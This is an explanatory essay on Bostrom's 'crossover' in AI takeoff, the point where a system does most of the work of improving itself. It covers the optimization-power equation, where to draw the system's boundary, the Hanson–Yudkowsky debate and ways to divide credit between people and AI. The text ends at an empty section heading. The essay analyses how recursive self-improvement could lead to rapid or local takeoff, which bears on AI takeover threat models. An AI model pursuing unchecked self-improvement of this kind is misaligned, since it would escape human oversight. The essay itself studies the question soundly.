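# The crossover point where an AI's self-improvement outweighs outside research effort

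## What the crossover is and what has to be judged

The crossover is the point in an AI system's development after which most of the effort that improves the system comes from the system itself. Until then, human researchers and engineers do most of that work, with whatever help the AI can give. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the threshold in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how machines might surpass human intelligence and what would follow. The crossover matters mainly because Bostrom expected that, after it, each gain in the system's ability would add substantially to the effort behind the next gain, and progress could become very fast.

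In the chapter, Bostrom asks how long a machine that has reached roughly the level of an ordinary human adult would need to reach "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. The takeoff is the period between these two levels, and the crossover happens at some point during it.

### Effort and resistance

Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality, so an hour from a gifted researcher counts for more than an hour from a beginner. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to raise the system's capability with a given amount of that effort.

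Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In an invented example, people and machines apply 120 units of effort to a system whose recalcitrance is 10, so its capability rises by 12 units a month. Doubling the effort would raise that rate to 24, while doubling the recalcitrance instead would lower it to 6.

Recalcitrance can rise or fall. Developers usually make the easiest improvements first, leaving harder ones for later, but Bostrom also gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again. Recalcitrance also depends on whether a project is improving an AI's algorithms, its content (what it knows) or its hardware. A team that has run out of algorithmic ideas may still get a better system by buying more computers.

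Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its terms. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of the book's main argument, found the model useful for spelling out intuitions but pointed out that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. The missing units matter less for the crossover than for forecasts of speed, because judging whether a system has passed the crossover requires comparing the AI's effort with outside effort, not measuring recalcitrance. That comparison still needs a common unit for a week of an engineer's time and a week of work by thousands of copies of an AI.

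### Three sources of effort

Optimization power comes from three places, which Bostrom writes as O_system, O_project and O_world.

O_system is the design work that the AI does on itself, and it starts out small. Bostrom counts designing a successor as self-improvement, so an AI that finds a cheaper way to train its successor contributes to O_system.

O_project is the work of the programmers and engineers in the organisation building the system. A single project usually has only a small part of the world's relevant talent. Bostrom cites the Manhattan Project as one exception, since it brought a very large fraction of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos.

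O_world is work done elsewhere that the project can use, such as a better algorithm from a university group or a faster chip from a manufacturer. It covers only effort that improves this system, so a project can outweigh the rest of the world even when most of the world's researchers work somewhere else. It also excludes the earlier outside work that the project started with. Bostrom notes that a project working in complete isolation has an O_world of about zero, even though its computers, scientific concepts and staff's education all came from outside.

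The system passes the crossover when

O_system > O_project + O_world

If the project's staff supply 40 units of effort and the world supplies 25, the system has to supply more than 65, or over half of the total. Benthall writes total effort as αI + β, where I is the system's intelligence, αI is its own contribution and β is everything from outside. The crossover comes when I exceeds β/α, if outside effort stays constant.

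Outside effort probably won't stay constant. Bostrom expects it to grow once a system looks promising, because researchers work harder, the project hires more of them and investors pay for more compute (computing power). An AI's contribution could therefore grow a lot without catching up with the outside contribution. A company could also push its system past the crossover by taking half its researchers off the project, even though the AI would be no more capable and progress would be slower. So the fact that an AI contributes most of the progress is, by itself, weak evidence that progress is fast.

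### Two phases of growth

At the start of the takeoff, people supply most of the optimization power. The system may already be working on its own improvement, but progress speeds up mainly because more people and money go into the research.

After the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort that goes into improving it, so any rise in its capability produces a roughly proportional rise in that effort. Bostrom calls this regime strong recursive self-improvement. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential, and he also works through a case where growth is steeper.

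*Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, illustrates why it matters how much of a project's input comes from its own output. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, a feedback effect too small to notice. If Google's products instead organised its employees' whole day, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the staff almost 10% more productive, and the feedback would start to matter. The post therefore restates the crossover as the point where a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs.

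Bostrom's diagram places the crossover between human-level AI and strong superintelligence, though he says only that a system "may" pass it. Purely as an illustration, one scenario in the following chapter supposes that it takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. One participant in the reading group's discussion objected that the chapter gives no quantitative sense of where the crossover lies, and that projects attract more effort all the time without coming to rival the rest of the world. The objection is fair, because Bostrom argues that effort will grow but doesn't show how much growth would be enough to reach the crossover.

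The placement is also an expectation, not part of the definition. A system that was poor at many things but excellent at AI research could satisfy the inequality before it matched an ordinary adult in all areas. Earlier in the book, Bostrom allows that an intelligence explosion might begin with a system that was below human level in most respects but had a talent for coding and AI research.

### Two qualifications that summaries drop

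Bostrom adds a bracketed condition to the inequality, that the system's effort has to dominate "across all significant dimensions of improvement". Read strictly, this requires much more than a majority of the total effort. An AI might write nearly all of a laboratory's code and run nearly all of its experiments, while people choose the research directions and other companies design the chips. That AI may well be past the crossover when measured by total effort, but it isn't on the strict reading if choosing directions or designing chips counts as a significant dimension. Bostrom never lists the dimensions. His own division of improvements into algorithms, content and hardware is the natural candidate, and it would require an AI to dominate hardware design as well. Any claim that the crossover has arrived should therefore specify whether it refers to total effort or to every significant dimension.

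An endnote to the chapter adds that the system may reach the landmarks on Bostrom's diagram gradually, over an interval in which it outperforms the outside research team on more and more of the tasks involved in improving it. The crossover could then span months or years.

The endnote also shifts the test slightly, from how much effort the system supplies to how many tasks it does better than people. These measures can give different results, because an AI might be better than the team at most tasks while the team still does them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates research that AI could do as well as people at equal cost from research that AI actually does, since slow adoption or regulation can keep people in the job.

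### Older arguments and a disputed phrase

The idea behind the crossover goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, quoted at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

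Good's argument starts with a machine that already beats everyone at everything. It leaves out the earlier period when the crossover happens, in which AI is good at some parts of research and people are better at the rest.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) listed "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons why AIs might pass the human level quickly. Cunningham and colleagues credit his writings of 2001 and 2008 with popularising, and plausibly coining, the now standard phrase "recursive self-improvement". Bostrom uses the phrase in his book for an AI that designs a better version of itself, which then designs a better one again. This process can begin well before the AI does most of the improvement work, and only the "strong" kind requires the crossover.

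Yudkowsky describes a rival view, which he attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson. On this view, one AI is tiny next to an economy of seven billion people, so the world's contributions to AI research will dominate for some time, even after AIs match human beings. In Bostrom's terms, O_world stays too large for a single AI to reach the crossover. The strength of this argument depends heavily on whether one counts a single AI or all of them together.

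The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has drifted, and companies now often use it for full automation, in which AI carries out the whole process of its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 definition of this kind by Favaro and Clark, along with looser ones that would fit almost any technology, but prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration. The table applies each meaning to an AI that supplies 60% of the effort behind its own improvement.

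| Meaning | What it requires | Does an AI supplying 60% of the effort meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to its own improvement | Some feedback from a technology to its later development | Yes |
| Crossover | More effort from the system than from all outside sources | Yes on the total, though perhaps not in every significant dimension |
| Full automation | AI carries out the whole process | No |
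| Self-sustaining acceleration | Growth keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed | The share doesn't settle it |

Full automation is a stricter condition than the crossover, so a company that has not reached "recursive self-improvement" as it defines the term may already be past Bostrom's threshold. Full automation also doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues point out, against Good, that new ideas may become harder to find or that a shortage of some input may slow self-improvement.

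### How a frontier model is built

Bostrom wrote about a "seed AI" that would rework its own architecture, and thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would soon write one on a personal computer. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, are made by a more industrial process. Researchers think of changes they might make, such as to the network's design, the training data or the training procedure. They code these changes and try them on small models, where many fail. They include the ones that work in a large training run, which trains the model first on an enormous body of data and then on tasks with feedback. They then test the finished model, and use the results to help decide what to try next.

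AI research uses compute to run experiments, train the final model, and run the AIs that help with the research. The need for compute can slow this work. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, examines two such obstacles: a fixed stock of compute limits how many experiments a laboratory can run in parallel, and training each new generation of models could take months.

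The AI's own contribution comes largely through agents, which are models that work on a task with tools such as a code editor or a connection to a computing cluster. An agent takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it finishes or gets stuck. An agent running on this year's model can write code for next year's and launch the experiments that test it. Models can also produce or select training data for their successors. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says this is plausibly already happening, and describes the automation of AI research as having only just begun.

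The same report breaks recent progress into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability) improves about threefold. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by a little over eleven each year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten.

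With those figures, whether an AI contributes a majority of progress depends on the estimate of algorithmic gains and on whether spending counts. Counted in doublings, better algorithms supply about 1.6 of the 3.5 doublings a year, or 45%, so an AI that did all the algorithmic research and nothing else would fall just short of half. But the report also cites an estimate of sixfold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, which would raise the share to 58%. If spending is left out because money isn't design effort, the share is 73% even with only 1.6 doublings from algorithms.

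### The questions in order

Judging whether an AI has passed the crossover requires answering these questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What is the system? It could be one model, a model together with its copies and successors, or all the AI that a company uses. The choice also fixes what counts as outside effort.
2. When people and AI produce an improvement together, how much of the credit goes to each?
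3. If the AI's share exceeds half, what follows for the speed of progress?
4. How much does a gain in capability add to the next gain?
5. What share of the research does AI do now?
6. How much faster is progress than it would be without AI's help?
7. Given all that, when did the crossover happen, or when is it likely to?

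## Deciding what counts as the system and what counts as outside

Finding the crossover point means comparing a system's own effort to improve itself with the effort that comes from outside, so the first step is to decide what counts as part of the system. If a group of AI agents supplies 12 of every 100 units of effort, counting the group as part of the system moves those 12 units from the outside total to the system's own.

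The system could plausibly be one running model that alters itself, a model together with its copies and successors, a whole company including its human staff, or all the AI in the world.

### The four boundaries

Under the narrowest boundary, "self-improvement" literally means a program changing itself while it runs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the strictest version as the Gödel Machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2007. This theoretical agent can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. The narrow boundary is attractive because nobody has to decide which later programs still count as the same system.

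The idea of a single program that rewrites itself doesn't fit language models well, because a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while the model works. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the bare model from the agent, which also includes the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model. STOP, a system covered in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), rewrites some of that surrounding software but leaves the model alone, so it changes itself only if the agent counts as the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine, covered in the same survey, drops Schmidhuber's requirement that a change be proved useful before it is made. It tests its changes instead, and keeps an archive of varied agents so that promising changes can develop along several paths, which means the system that improves is a family of programs.

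A worse fault of the narrow boundary as a test for the crossover is that it excludes an AI's work on the next model. An AI could write all of that model's code and run every experiment, and none of this work would count because the AI's own weights never changed.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) counts designing a successor as self-improvement, which puts the boundary around a model and its descendants. Later writers mostly agree that the "self" need not be a single program. Genewein and colleagues say the word is purely structural and means only that the process of improvement refers back to itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, whether or not any program rewrites its own code.

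Copies of the AI also count as part of the system. Bostrom says that running more instances of a program on additional computers amplifies its collective intelligence, though he adds in an endnote that the copies must coordinate to get the full benefit.

Deciding what counts as a successor is awkward. A company may train its next model from scratch, so that its only link to the old model is the work the old model did on the code, data and experiments. The company may also use a small model to grade the main model's answers, or a specialised one to filter training data. These models help to improve the main model but are neither copies nor successors of it.

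The third boundary also includes the human staff. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, which may include people, laboratories, computers and the procedures for testing new models, because a gain in an AI's research ability has to pass through all of these before it produces a better model. Most of the gain can survive heavy human involvement if people check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently, while a highly autonomous workflow may lose most of it, for instance because its results fail testing.

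The company is therefore a sensible unit for studying feedback but a poor one for the crossover, because it counts employees' work as self-improvement when the crossover is meant to compare the AI's contribution with people's. This problem would shrink if agents came to do nearly all the work inside companies. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from 2026, predicts that each leading American laboratory's effective workforce will grow within a year or two from thousands to tens and then hundreds of thousands, the vast majority of them AIs. Headcount is a weak guide to effort, though, since a hundred thousand agents running minor tests might contribute less than a few people with good ideas.

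The widest boundary includes every AI system, whoever owns it, and leaves only people's effort outside. This boundary suits the question a non-specialist probably has in mind, which is whether people or machines are now doing most of the work of improving AI. It also fits models of the whole field, such as the basic model by Cunningham and colleagues, which has a single variable for AI capability and no separate companies. However, nobody directs "all AI" as a single project, and measuring its share would require records from every company.

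### Inherited help and ongoing help

Two of Bostrom's endnotes settle many of the harder cases. Under note 19, only ongoing help counts as outside effort. Without a rule like this, no system could ever pass the crossover, because its own effort would have to outweigh centuries of science and engineering. The rule also suits an equation about the rate of improvement, since past work affects how capable the system already is and how hard the next step will be, but is not part of the effort being applied now.

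In note 20, Bostrom says that if a seed AI and a second system are each good at enhancing the other, one could view them as parts of a larger system and analyse that instead. The larger system would then include the grading model and the data filter from the earlier example, as long as the main model also helps to improve them.

The merging has no obvious stopping point. Researchers improve the AI, and an AI that writes good code makes the researchers more productive, so the same reasoning would count the staff as part of the system. Bostrom can't intend that, because his inequality counts the project's staff as outside the system. The note makes sense only if it is limited to AI systems.

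How these rules work becomes clearer with the inputs that go into a real model.

Most **human-written training data** already existed when the project began, so it counts as inherited. Bostrom describes the internet as ready-made content that a capable system could absorb quickly, and treats it as a reason why recalcitrance might be low. Existing data therefore affects recalcitrance, the denominator of his equation, and adds nothing to outside effort. But a physicist whom the company pays to write worked solutions for the next training run is contributing design effort now, from outside the system. Someone who posts on a forum this year may also improve the model, but isn't trying to design anything. Since optimization power means design effort, the post is best left out, though Bostrom doesn't discuss the case.

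Computers that the project already owned are inherited, while improvements that the semiconductor industry makes during the project are outside help. Buying more chips during the project is harder to classify. Bostrom lists buying computing power as one way people's inputs might grow, but elsewhere he discusses it under the recalcitrance of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by treating human labour, data, training compute, experiment compute and the compute used to run AIs as separate inputs.

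Chips also affect the count indirectly, because a company can use them to run more copies of its model. Suppose its agents supply 40 units of effort and everyone else supplies 60. If the company doubles its stock of chips and the extra agents are as useful as the first ones, the agents now supply 80 units out of 140, or 57%. The system has passed the crossover because the company bought hardware, even though the model hasn't changed. If the extra agents are only half as useful, the agents supply 60 units out of 120, which is exactly half and just short of the crossover.

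Open research counts as inherited if it was published before the project started and as outside help if it was published during the project, so the count depends on the starting date. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. It was outside help for a company founded in 2015, but it is inherited for a model that the company began building in 2026. Restarting the count with each new model will therefore show less outside help than counting from the company's founding. The cleanest solution is to choose a period, such as the past year, and count all the effort that went into the model during it.

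If engineers use a competitor's coding agent, or train their model on answers that the competitor's model wrote, that help comes from outside their model's own line. Under note 20, the two models could form a single system, but only if each helps the other.

The table gives the results for each boundary. The results for a single running model are the same as for a model with its successors, except that other agents at the same company may also count as outside.

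| Input | Model with copies and successors | Whole company | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from before the chosen period | Inherited, so left out | Inherited, so left out | Inherited, so left out |
| Solutions that paid experts write now | Outside | Inside if the experts are staff | Outside |
| New chip designs from a supplier | Outside | Outside | Outside, apart from AI's share of the design work |
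| New research from a university | Outside | Outside | Outside, apart from AI's share of the research |
| A rival's model | Outside, unless the two models improve each other | Outside | Inside |

### One model, four verdicts

Suppose 100 units of effort go into improving a company's model over a year. The company's agents, all running on that model or its predecessors, supply 40 units. The company's staff supply 35, people elsewhere supply 13, and other companies' AI supplies 12.

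| Boundary | Effort from inside | Past half? |
|---|---|---|
| One running model | 0, if the agents work only on the successor | No |
| Model with copies and successors | 40 | No |
| Whole company | 40 + 35 = 75 | Yes |
| All AI | 40 + 12 = 52 | Yes |

Two people could agree on every fact about this model and still disagree about whether it has passed the crossover. By Bostrom's definition it hasn't, because its own line supplies 40 units and outside sources supply 60. If the crossover is instead the point where AI does most of the work, the model has passed it, but only just, because AI supplies 52 units. Moving three units of credit from the agents to the people who direct them would lower that to 49, so the result depends heavily on how one divides credit for joint work.

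The company's 75% means very little, because it would get the same score without any AI if its staff supplied 75 units and 25 came from outside. For example, a secretive firm writing accounting software in 1985 could easily have passed this test.

The 52% covers the effort behind only one model. If AI as a whole is the system, the share should cover the effort behind all models. Suppose a second company's model also receives 100 units of effort, of which AI supplies only 30. Across both models, AI supplies 82 of 200 units, or 41%, so AI as a whole has not passed the crossover. AI might supply more than half of the effort at a leading laboratory long before it does in the rest of the industry.

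For Bostrom's threshold, the system should include the model, its copies and successors, and any other AI that improves it and that it improves in return. A separate, clearly labeled figure for all AI is also useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly says that any claim of autonomous self-improvement must specify how much people are involved, and where.

### Counting a project's own outputs

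*Superintelligence 6* (Katja Grace, 2014) restates the crossover as the point where a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. This lets us apply the test to a whole company without making it trivial. The company's researchers are inputs, but the company didn't produce them, so their work doesn't count towards the self-produced share even though they are on the payroll. In the worked example, only the agents' 40 units are the company's own output, and the result is the same as for the model with its successors.

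Her Google example follows this rule. The employees are part of Google throughout, but better search improves Google's own work only during the 0.5% of their time they spend searching.

Grace's restatement is stricter than Bostrom's definition in one respect, because it counts inputs other than design effort. These include electricity, chips and purchased data, which an AI company mostly gets from others. A model might do nearly all of its own design work and still fail Grace's test if its company buys everything else.

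The end of the Google example is also less clear than the beginning. Grace says that Google would have reached the crossover once its products organised its employees' whole day. But people would still be doing the research. The example shows how strongly Google's work responds to its products, and that response can be strong even when the products do little design work themselves.

Grace also compares two imaginary projects that each start at a tenth of the world's size and grow at the same initial pace. One supplies all its own inputs, so it is past the crossover from the start. The other gets most of its inputs from the world and doesn't reach the crossover until it is as large as the world. The self-supplied project takes off much sooner and more abruptly, so how close a project is to the crossover matters a great deal. Grace finds it hard to imagine a real project supplying most of its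 own inputs.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson had already raised this difficulty in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He asked readers to imagine they were investors considering a plan from UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company will keep the improvements to itself and use each better tool to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

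Tools improve each other, and Hanson agreed that this contributes to growth. But bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have been large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

His real-life case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, then led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few groups have had a better head start in a more important technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

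Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He then asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to succeed where UberTool would fail.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepted that Engelbart could not have outpaced the rest of the world and offered two explanations. The first is that the tools improved the wrong part of the work. A word processor makes typing and rearranging text easier, but the hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the effort went into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. Such a gain also tends to happen only once. Yudkowsky compared it to a compiler (a program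 that translates code for a computer to run) that makes itself 50% faster but is no better at finding the next improvement.

The other explanation is that most of the progress came from elsewhere. If a company creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity speeds up its progress by 0.5%. As in Grace's Google example, the speedup is the size of the improvement multiplied by the share of the process it reaches. Engelbart also had to buy his chips and electricity, and could not make either better or cheaper by improving his own software.

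Yudkowsky thought that an AI could escape both limits. If UberTool were itself a mind, it could take over more and more of the intellectual work that the outside world was doing, and each improvement would then affect a larger share of the process.

The first half of this reply is better supported now than when it was made. Burtsev describes agents that write and debug code, propose experiments and analyse results, which is much closer to the core of research than cutting and pasting text. Engelbart's failure is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it was in 2008. The second half only gives a condition for one project to get ahead of the others, without evidence that the condition will be met. A project that gets most of its ideas, chips and data from others is still in Engelbart's position, however clever its agents are.

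*Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay, gives a different reason why a small project could win. It argues that some future kind of AI might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. A small team could then succeed without the world's thousands of small insights, and the takeoff could be sharp and local even without recursive self-improvement. The essay says that this view is unusual and that language models have developed very differently, so it gives little reason to think that Hanson's objection doesn't apply to today's companies.

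### How far the objection reaches

Hanson asked whether one project could out-innovate the world. The crossover is easier to reach, because a system has to outweigh only the outside effort that goes into improving it. If the company in the worked example cut itself off from all outside help, 40 units of effort would remain from its agents and 35 from its staff. The agents' share would then be 53%, enough to pass the crossover, but total effort would have fallen by a quarter. Hanson would have no reason to find that surprising or to expect the company to take over the world.

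If we count all AI as the system, most of the objection no longer applies. It assumes that one project is small compared with everyone else, but all the world's AI need not be small. Millions of agents at many companies could produce Hanson's thousands of small insights and pass improvements to one another, so no single project would have to produce them all.

Even if AI supplied most of the effort, it would still depend on people. If people still ran the chip factories and power stations, or made most of the discoveries that AI research needed, their work would limit how much AI could speed up its own improvement. AI supplying most of the effort overall also would not put any one company ahead. In the worked example, AI supplies 52 of the 100 units, but 12 of those come from the company's rivals, who can use the same agents to improve their own models.

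## Choosing how to divide credit between AI and people

The worked example assigned 40 units of effort to a company's agents and 35 to its staff, but no company can measure such figures directly. An engineer might describe a problem, have an agent write code to solve it, then spend an hour finding the mistake in the code. Somebody has to decide how much of the result to credit to each.

Bostrom's inequality assumes that the credit has already been divided between AI and people, and it has no units that would help in dividing it. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a 2014 post, points out that his equation for the speed of improvement is the closest he comes to defining optimization power.

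Yudkowsky had suggested measuring optimisation in bits in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 post. The measure is based on the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the optimiser's own preferences, as the one it achieved. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit, so hitting a one-in-a-thousand target takes about 10 bits and a one-in-a-million target about 20. Bits can add up in the way Bostrom needs. If a researcher picks the best of a thousand research directions and an AI then finds the best of a thousand designs within that direction, each has contributed about 10 bits.

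Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact values for the vast majority of real problems. Having a unit also doesn't settle whose work to count. He gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers wrote it once, but the program had to search for good moves in every game. Under the rule that only ongoing help counts, the programmers' finished work is inherited and the search is Deep Blue's own.

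Without a usable unit of effort, people use proxies. These proxies agree when contributions add up, so "most of the effort" has a single meaning. Otherwise, the same AI can score well above half on one measure and well below half on another.

### Five measures

- The share of tasks or code is the fraction of the work items, such as experiments or lines of code, that AI completes.
- The share of cost is the fraction of research spending that goes on running AIs.
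- The marginal contribution is the percentage by which progress speeds up when the amount of AI work rises by 1%. Economists call this an elasticity.
- The counterfactual share is the fraction of the rate of progress that would disappear without AI help.
- The Shapley value is what a party adds on average over all the orders in which the parties could join the project. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group whose members cooperate.

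### When contributions add up

In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics because Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, and forces add.

When people and AI make separate improvements, several ways of dividing credit give the same answer. Suppose a company's staff find changes worth 0.8 doublings of algorithmic efficiency a year, while its agents find other changes worth 1.2 doublings. AI supplies 1.2 of the 2 doublings, or 60%. Without AI, the company would lose 60% of its progress. If the agents did 1% more, progress would rise by 0.6%. The agents add 1.2 doublings whether they join before or after the staff, so their Shapley value is also 60% of the total. AI's shares of tasks and cost are 60% too if every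 task is equally valuable and equally expensive.

Counting in doublings matters because improvements in efficiency usually multiply. If people find a change that makes training twice as efficient and AI finds one that makes it 1.5 times as efficient, the two changes together make it three times as efficient. Efficiency would be 33% lower without the AI's change and 50% lower without the people's change, and these losses add up to 83% rather than 100%. Measured in doublings, people contributed 1 and AI about 0.58, so people get 63% of the credit and AI gets 37%.

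Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, draw a distinction that helps to identify additive cases. If two people dump toxic waste in a lake, we can say that one caused more of the pollution, but if two people together cause a death, it makes no sense to say that one caused more of it. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. That figure would be much more informative if most advances came from either people alone or AI alone than if most were joint work.

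The counterfactual share has a simple link to the speed-up factor, the rate of progress with AI help divided by the rate without it. If AI makes progress *m* times as fast, then:

Counterfactual share = 1 − 1/*m*

A speed-up of 1.1 gives AI 9% of the credit, a speed-up of 1.5 gives it 33%, and a speed-up of 4 gives it 75%. AI gets exactly half when speed doubles (*m* = 2), assuming that contributions add up and that people would put in the same effort without AI. The speed-up also has to be in overall progress, which doesn't necessarily double when an engineer writes code twice as fast.

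AI's share of the credit also depends on what "without AI" means. In *Comparing the Strengths of Two Causes of an Effect*, Maxwell and Sober (2025) consider a woman with lung cancer who smoked and also inhaled asbestos for 30 years. To judge which had the stronger influence, they propose "zeroing-out" the causes, and they stress the need for baselines. For AI, the baseline could be a world with no AI tools or one with only the tools of a few years ago. Suppose a laboratory would progress at a rate of 1 with no AI and 1.2 with the older tools, and now progresses at 2.1. The counterfactual share is then 52% for AI as a whole and 43% for the improvement since the older tools.

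The credit AI gets also depends on whether the comparison removes one model or all AI. If a company lost access only to its own model, its engineers might switch to a competitor's and barely slow down. The model's counterfactual share would then be close to zero, even if losing all AI would halve the company's progress.

### When people and AI depend on each other

Suppose people alone would progress at a rate of 1, AI alone at 0, and both together at 3. Withdrawing AI lowers the rate from 3 to 1, a loss of 67%. Withdrawing people lowers it to 0, a loss of 100%. The two losses add up to 167% because each includes the full benefit of working together, so they can't be shares of a single whole.

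The Shapley value avoids the double counting. If people join first, they add 1 and AI then adds 2. If AI joins first, it adds 0 and people then add 3. On average, AI adds 1 and people add 2, so AI gets one-third of the credit. AI's share can therefore be two-thirds or one-third on the same facts, depending on the measure.

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat faced this problem in the early 1980s, when he and his program Eurisko designed fleets that won a tournament in a futuristic naval war game. He thought he deserved about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, but added that "neither party could have won alone". If that is right, each had a counterfactual share of 100% and a Shapley value of 50%, so his 60/40 split must measure something else, perhaps effort.

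Baron and colleagues describe two general ways to rank causes, by how necessary each cause was or by how close it came to being sufficient. A forest fire started by lightning couldn't have happened without oxygen, but a careless smoker might have started one without the lightning. Yet the lightning came much closer to being sufficient, since forests always contain oxygen and rarely burn. The counterfactual share measures necessity. In the joint example, AI is necessary for two-thirds of the progress but isn't sufficient for any of it.

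With two parties, the Shapley value credits each with what it could achieve alone, plus half of the extra they gain by working together. AI therefore gets more than half the credit only if it would achieve more alone than people would. An AI that made people a hundred times as productive but achieved nothing by itself would get 49.5% of the credit.

Comparing the two losses leads to the same conclusion. Losing AI does more damage than losing people only if AI alone would achieve more than people alone. This comparison fits Bostrom's inequality better than the doubling test does because it measures both sides in the same way. The doubling test compares the loss of AI with half of the total and does not measure what would happen without people.

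When people and AI achieve more together than the sum of what each would achieve alone, an AI that outperforms people must at least double the speed of progress. Doubling is then necessary for the crossover but doesn't prove that it has happened, because an AI can double the speed without outperforming people. When their work overlaps, the doubling test can be too strict. If people alone achieve 1, AI alone achieves 1.5 and both together achieve 1.8, adding AI falls short of doubling progress. Withdrawing AI loses only 44%, because people could do much of what it was doing, but withdrawing people loses just 17%, so AI is contributing more.

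Nobody can directly observe what AI would achieve alone. Under the rule about inherited help, "alone" should mean that the AI keeps existing chips and power stations but people stop contributing new ideas, code and decisions. A company could approximate this by giving one project to agents, another to people and a third to a mixed team. Cunningham and colleagues ask for much the same data on the returns to spending on "agentic, human, and hybrid labor" when training real language models.

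The Shapley value also has a weakness, because it depends on how many parties share the credit. In the joint example, suppose we split people into researchers and chip engineers, and nothing works without both. AI then adds something only when it joins last, so its share falls from 33% to 22%. If we instead keep people together but divide the AI into four specialised agents that are useful only as a set, the agents' combined share rises to 53%. The work is the same in both cases, so a Shapley value means little without a list of the parties.

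### Cost and marginal contribution

The joint example doesn't give enough information to work out AI's marginal contribution. If each extra agent is as useful as the last, 1% more agents would speed up progress by 0.67%. If AI's benefit grows with the square root of the number of agents, the gain would be 0.33%. Removing AI altogether would have the same effect in both cases.

Marginal contributions are hard to observe, so economists often infer them from costs. Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on researchers, $30 million on computing power for experiments and $10 million on running agents. If the last dollar spent on agents had brought more benefit than the last dollar spent on researchers, the laboratory could have gained by moving money from researchers to agents. A laboratory that spends well will keep adjusting until the last dollar spent on each brings the same benefit.

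Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of cost then equals its marginal contribution, as long as doubling every input would double the total research effort. In this example, 1% more agent work would raise research effort by 0.1%. If the laboratory spends badly, its budget still shows what it believes the inputs are worth. AI's share also depends on whether the total includes computing power for experiments. Bostrom's inequality compares design effort, and chips don't design anything, so excluding that computing power makes AI's share $10 million out of $70 million, or 14%.

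AI can matter a lot to a laboratory even if it makes up a small share of costs. Households spend little on water because it is cheap, but they couldn't live without it. Similarly, a laboratory might spend 10% of its budget on agents but lose half of its progress without them. The share of cost shows only what a little more AI would add, so it doesn't measure the total contribution that the crossover concerns.

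Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much AI companies spend running models for their own research, so outsiders can't yet calculate this share.

### Work done in sequence

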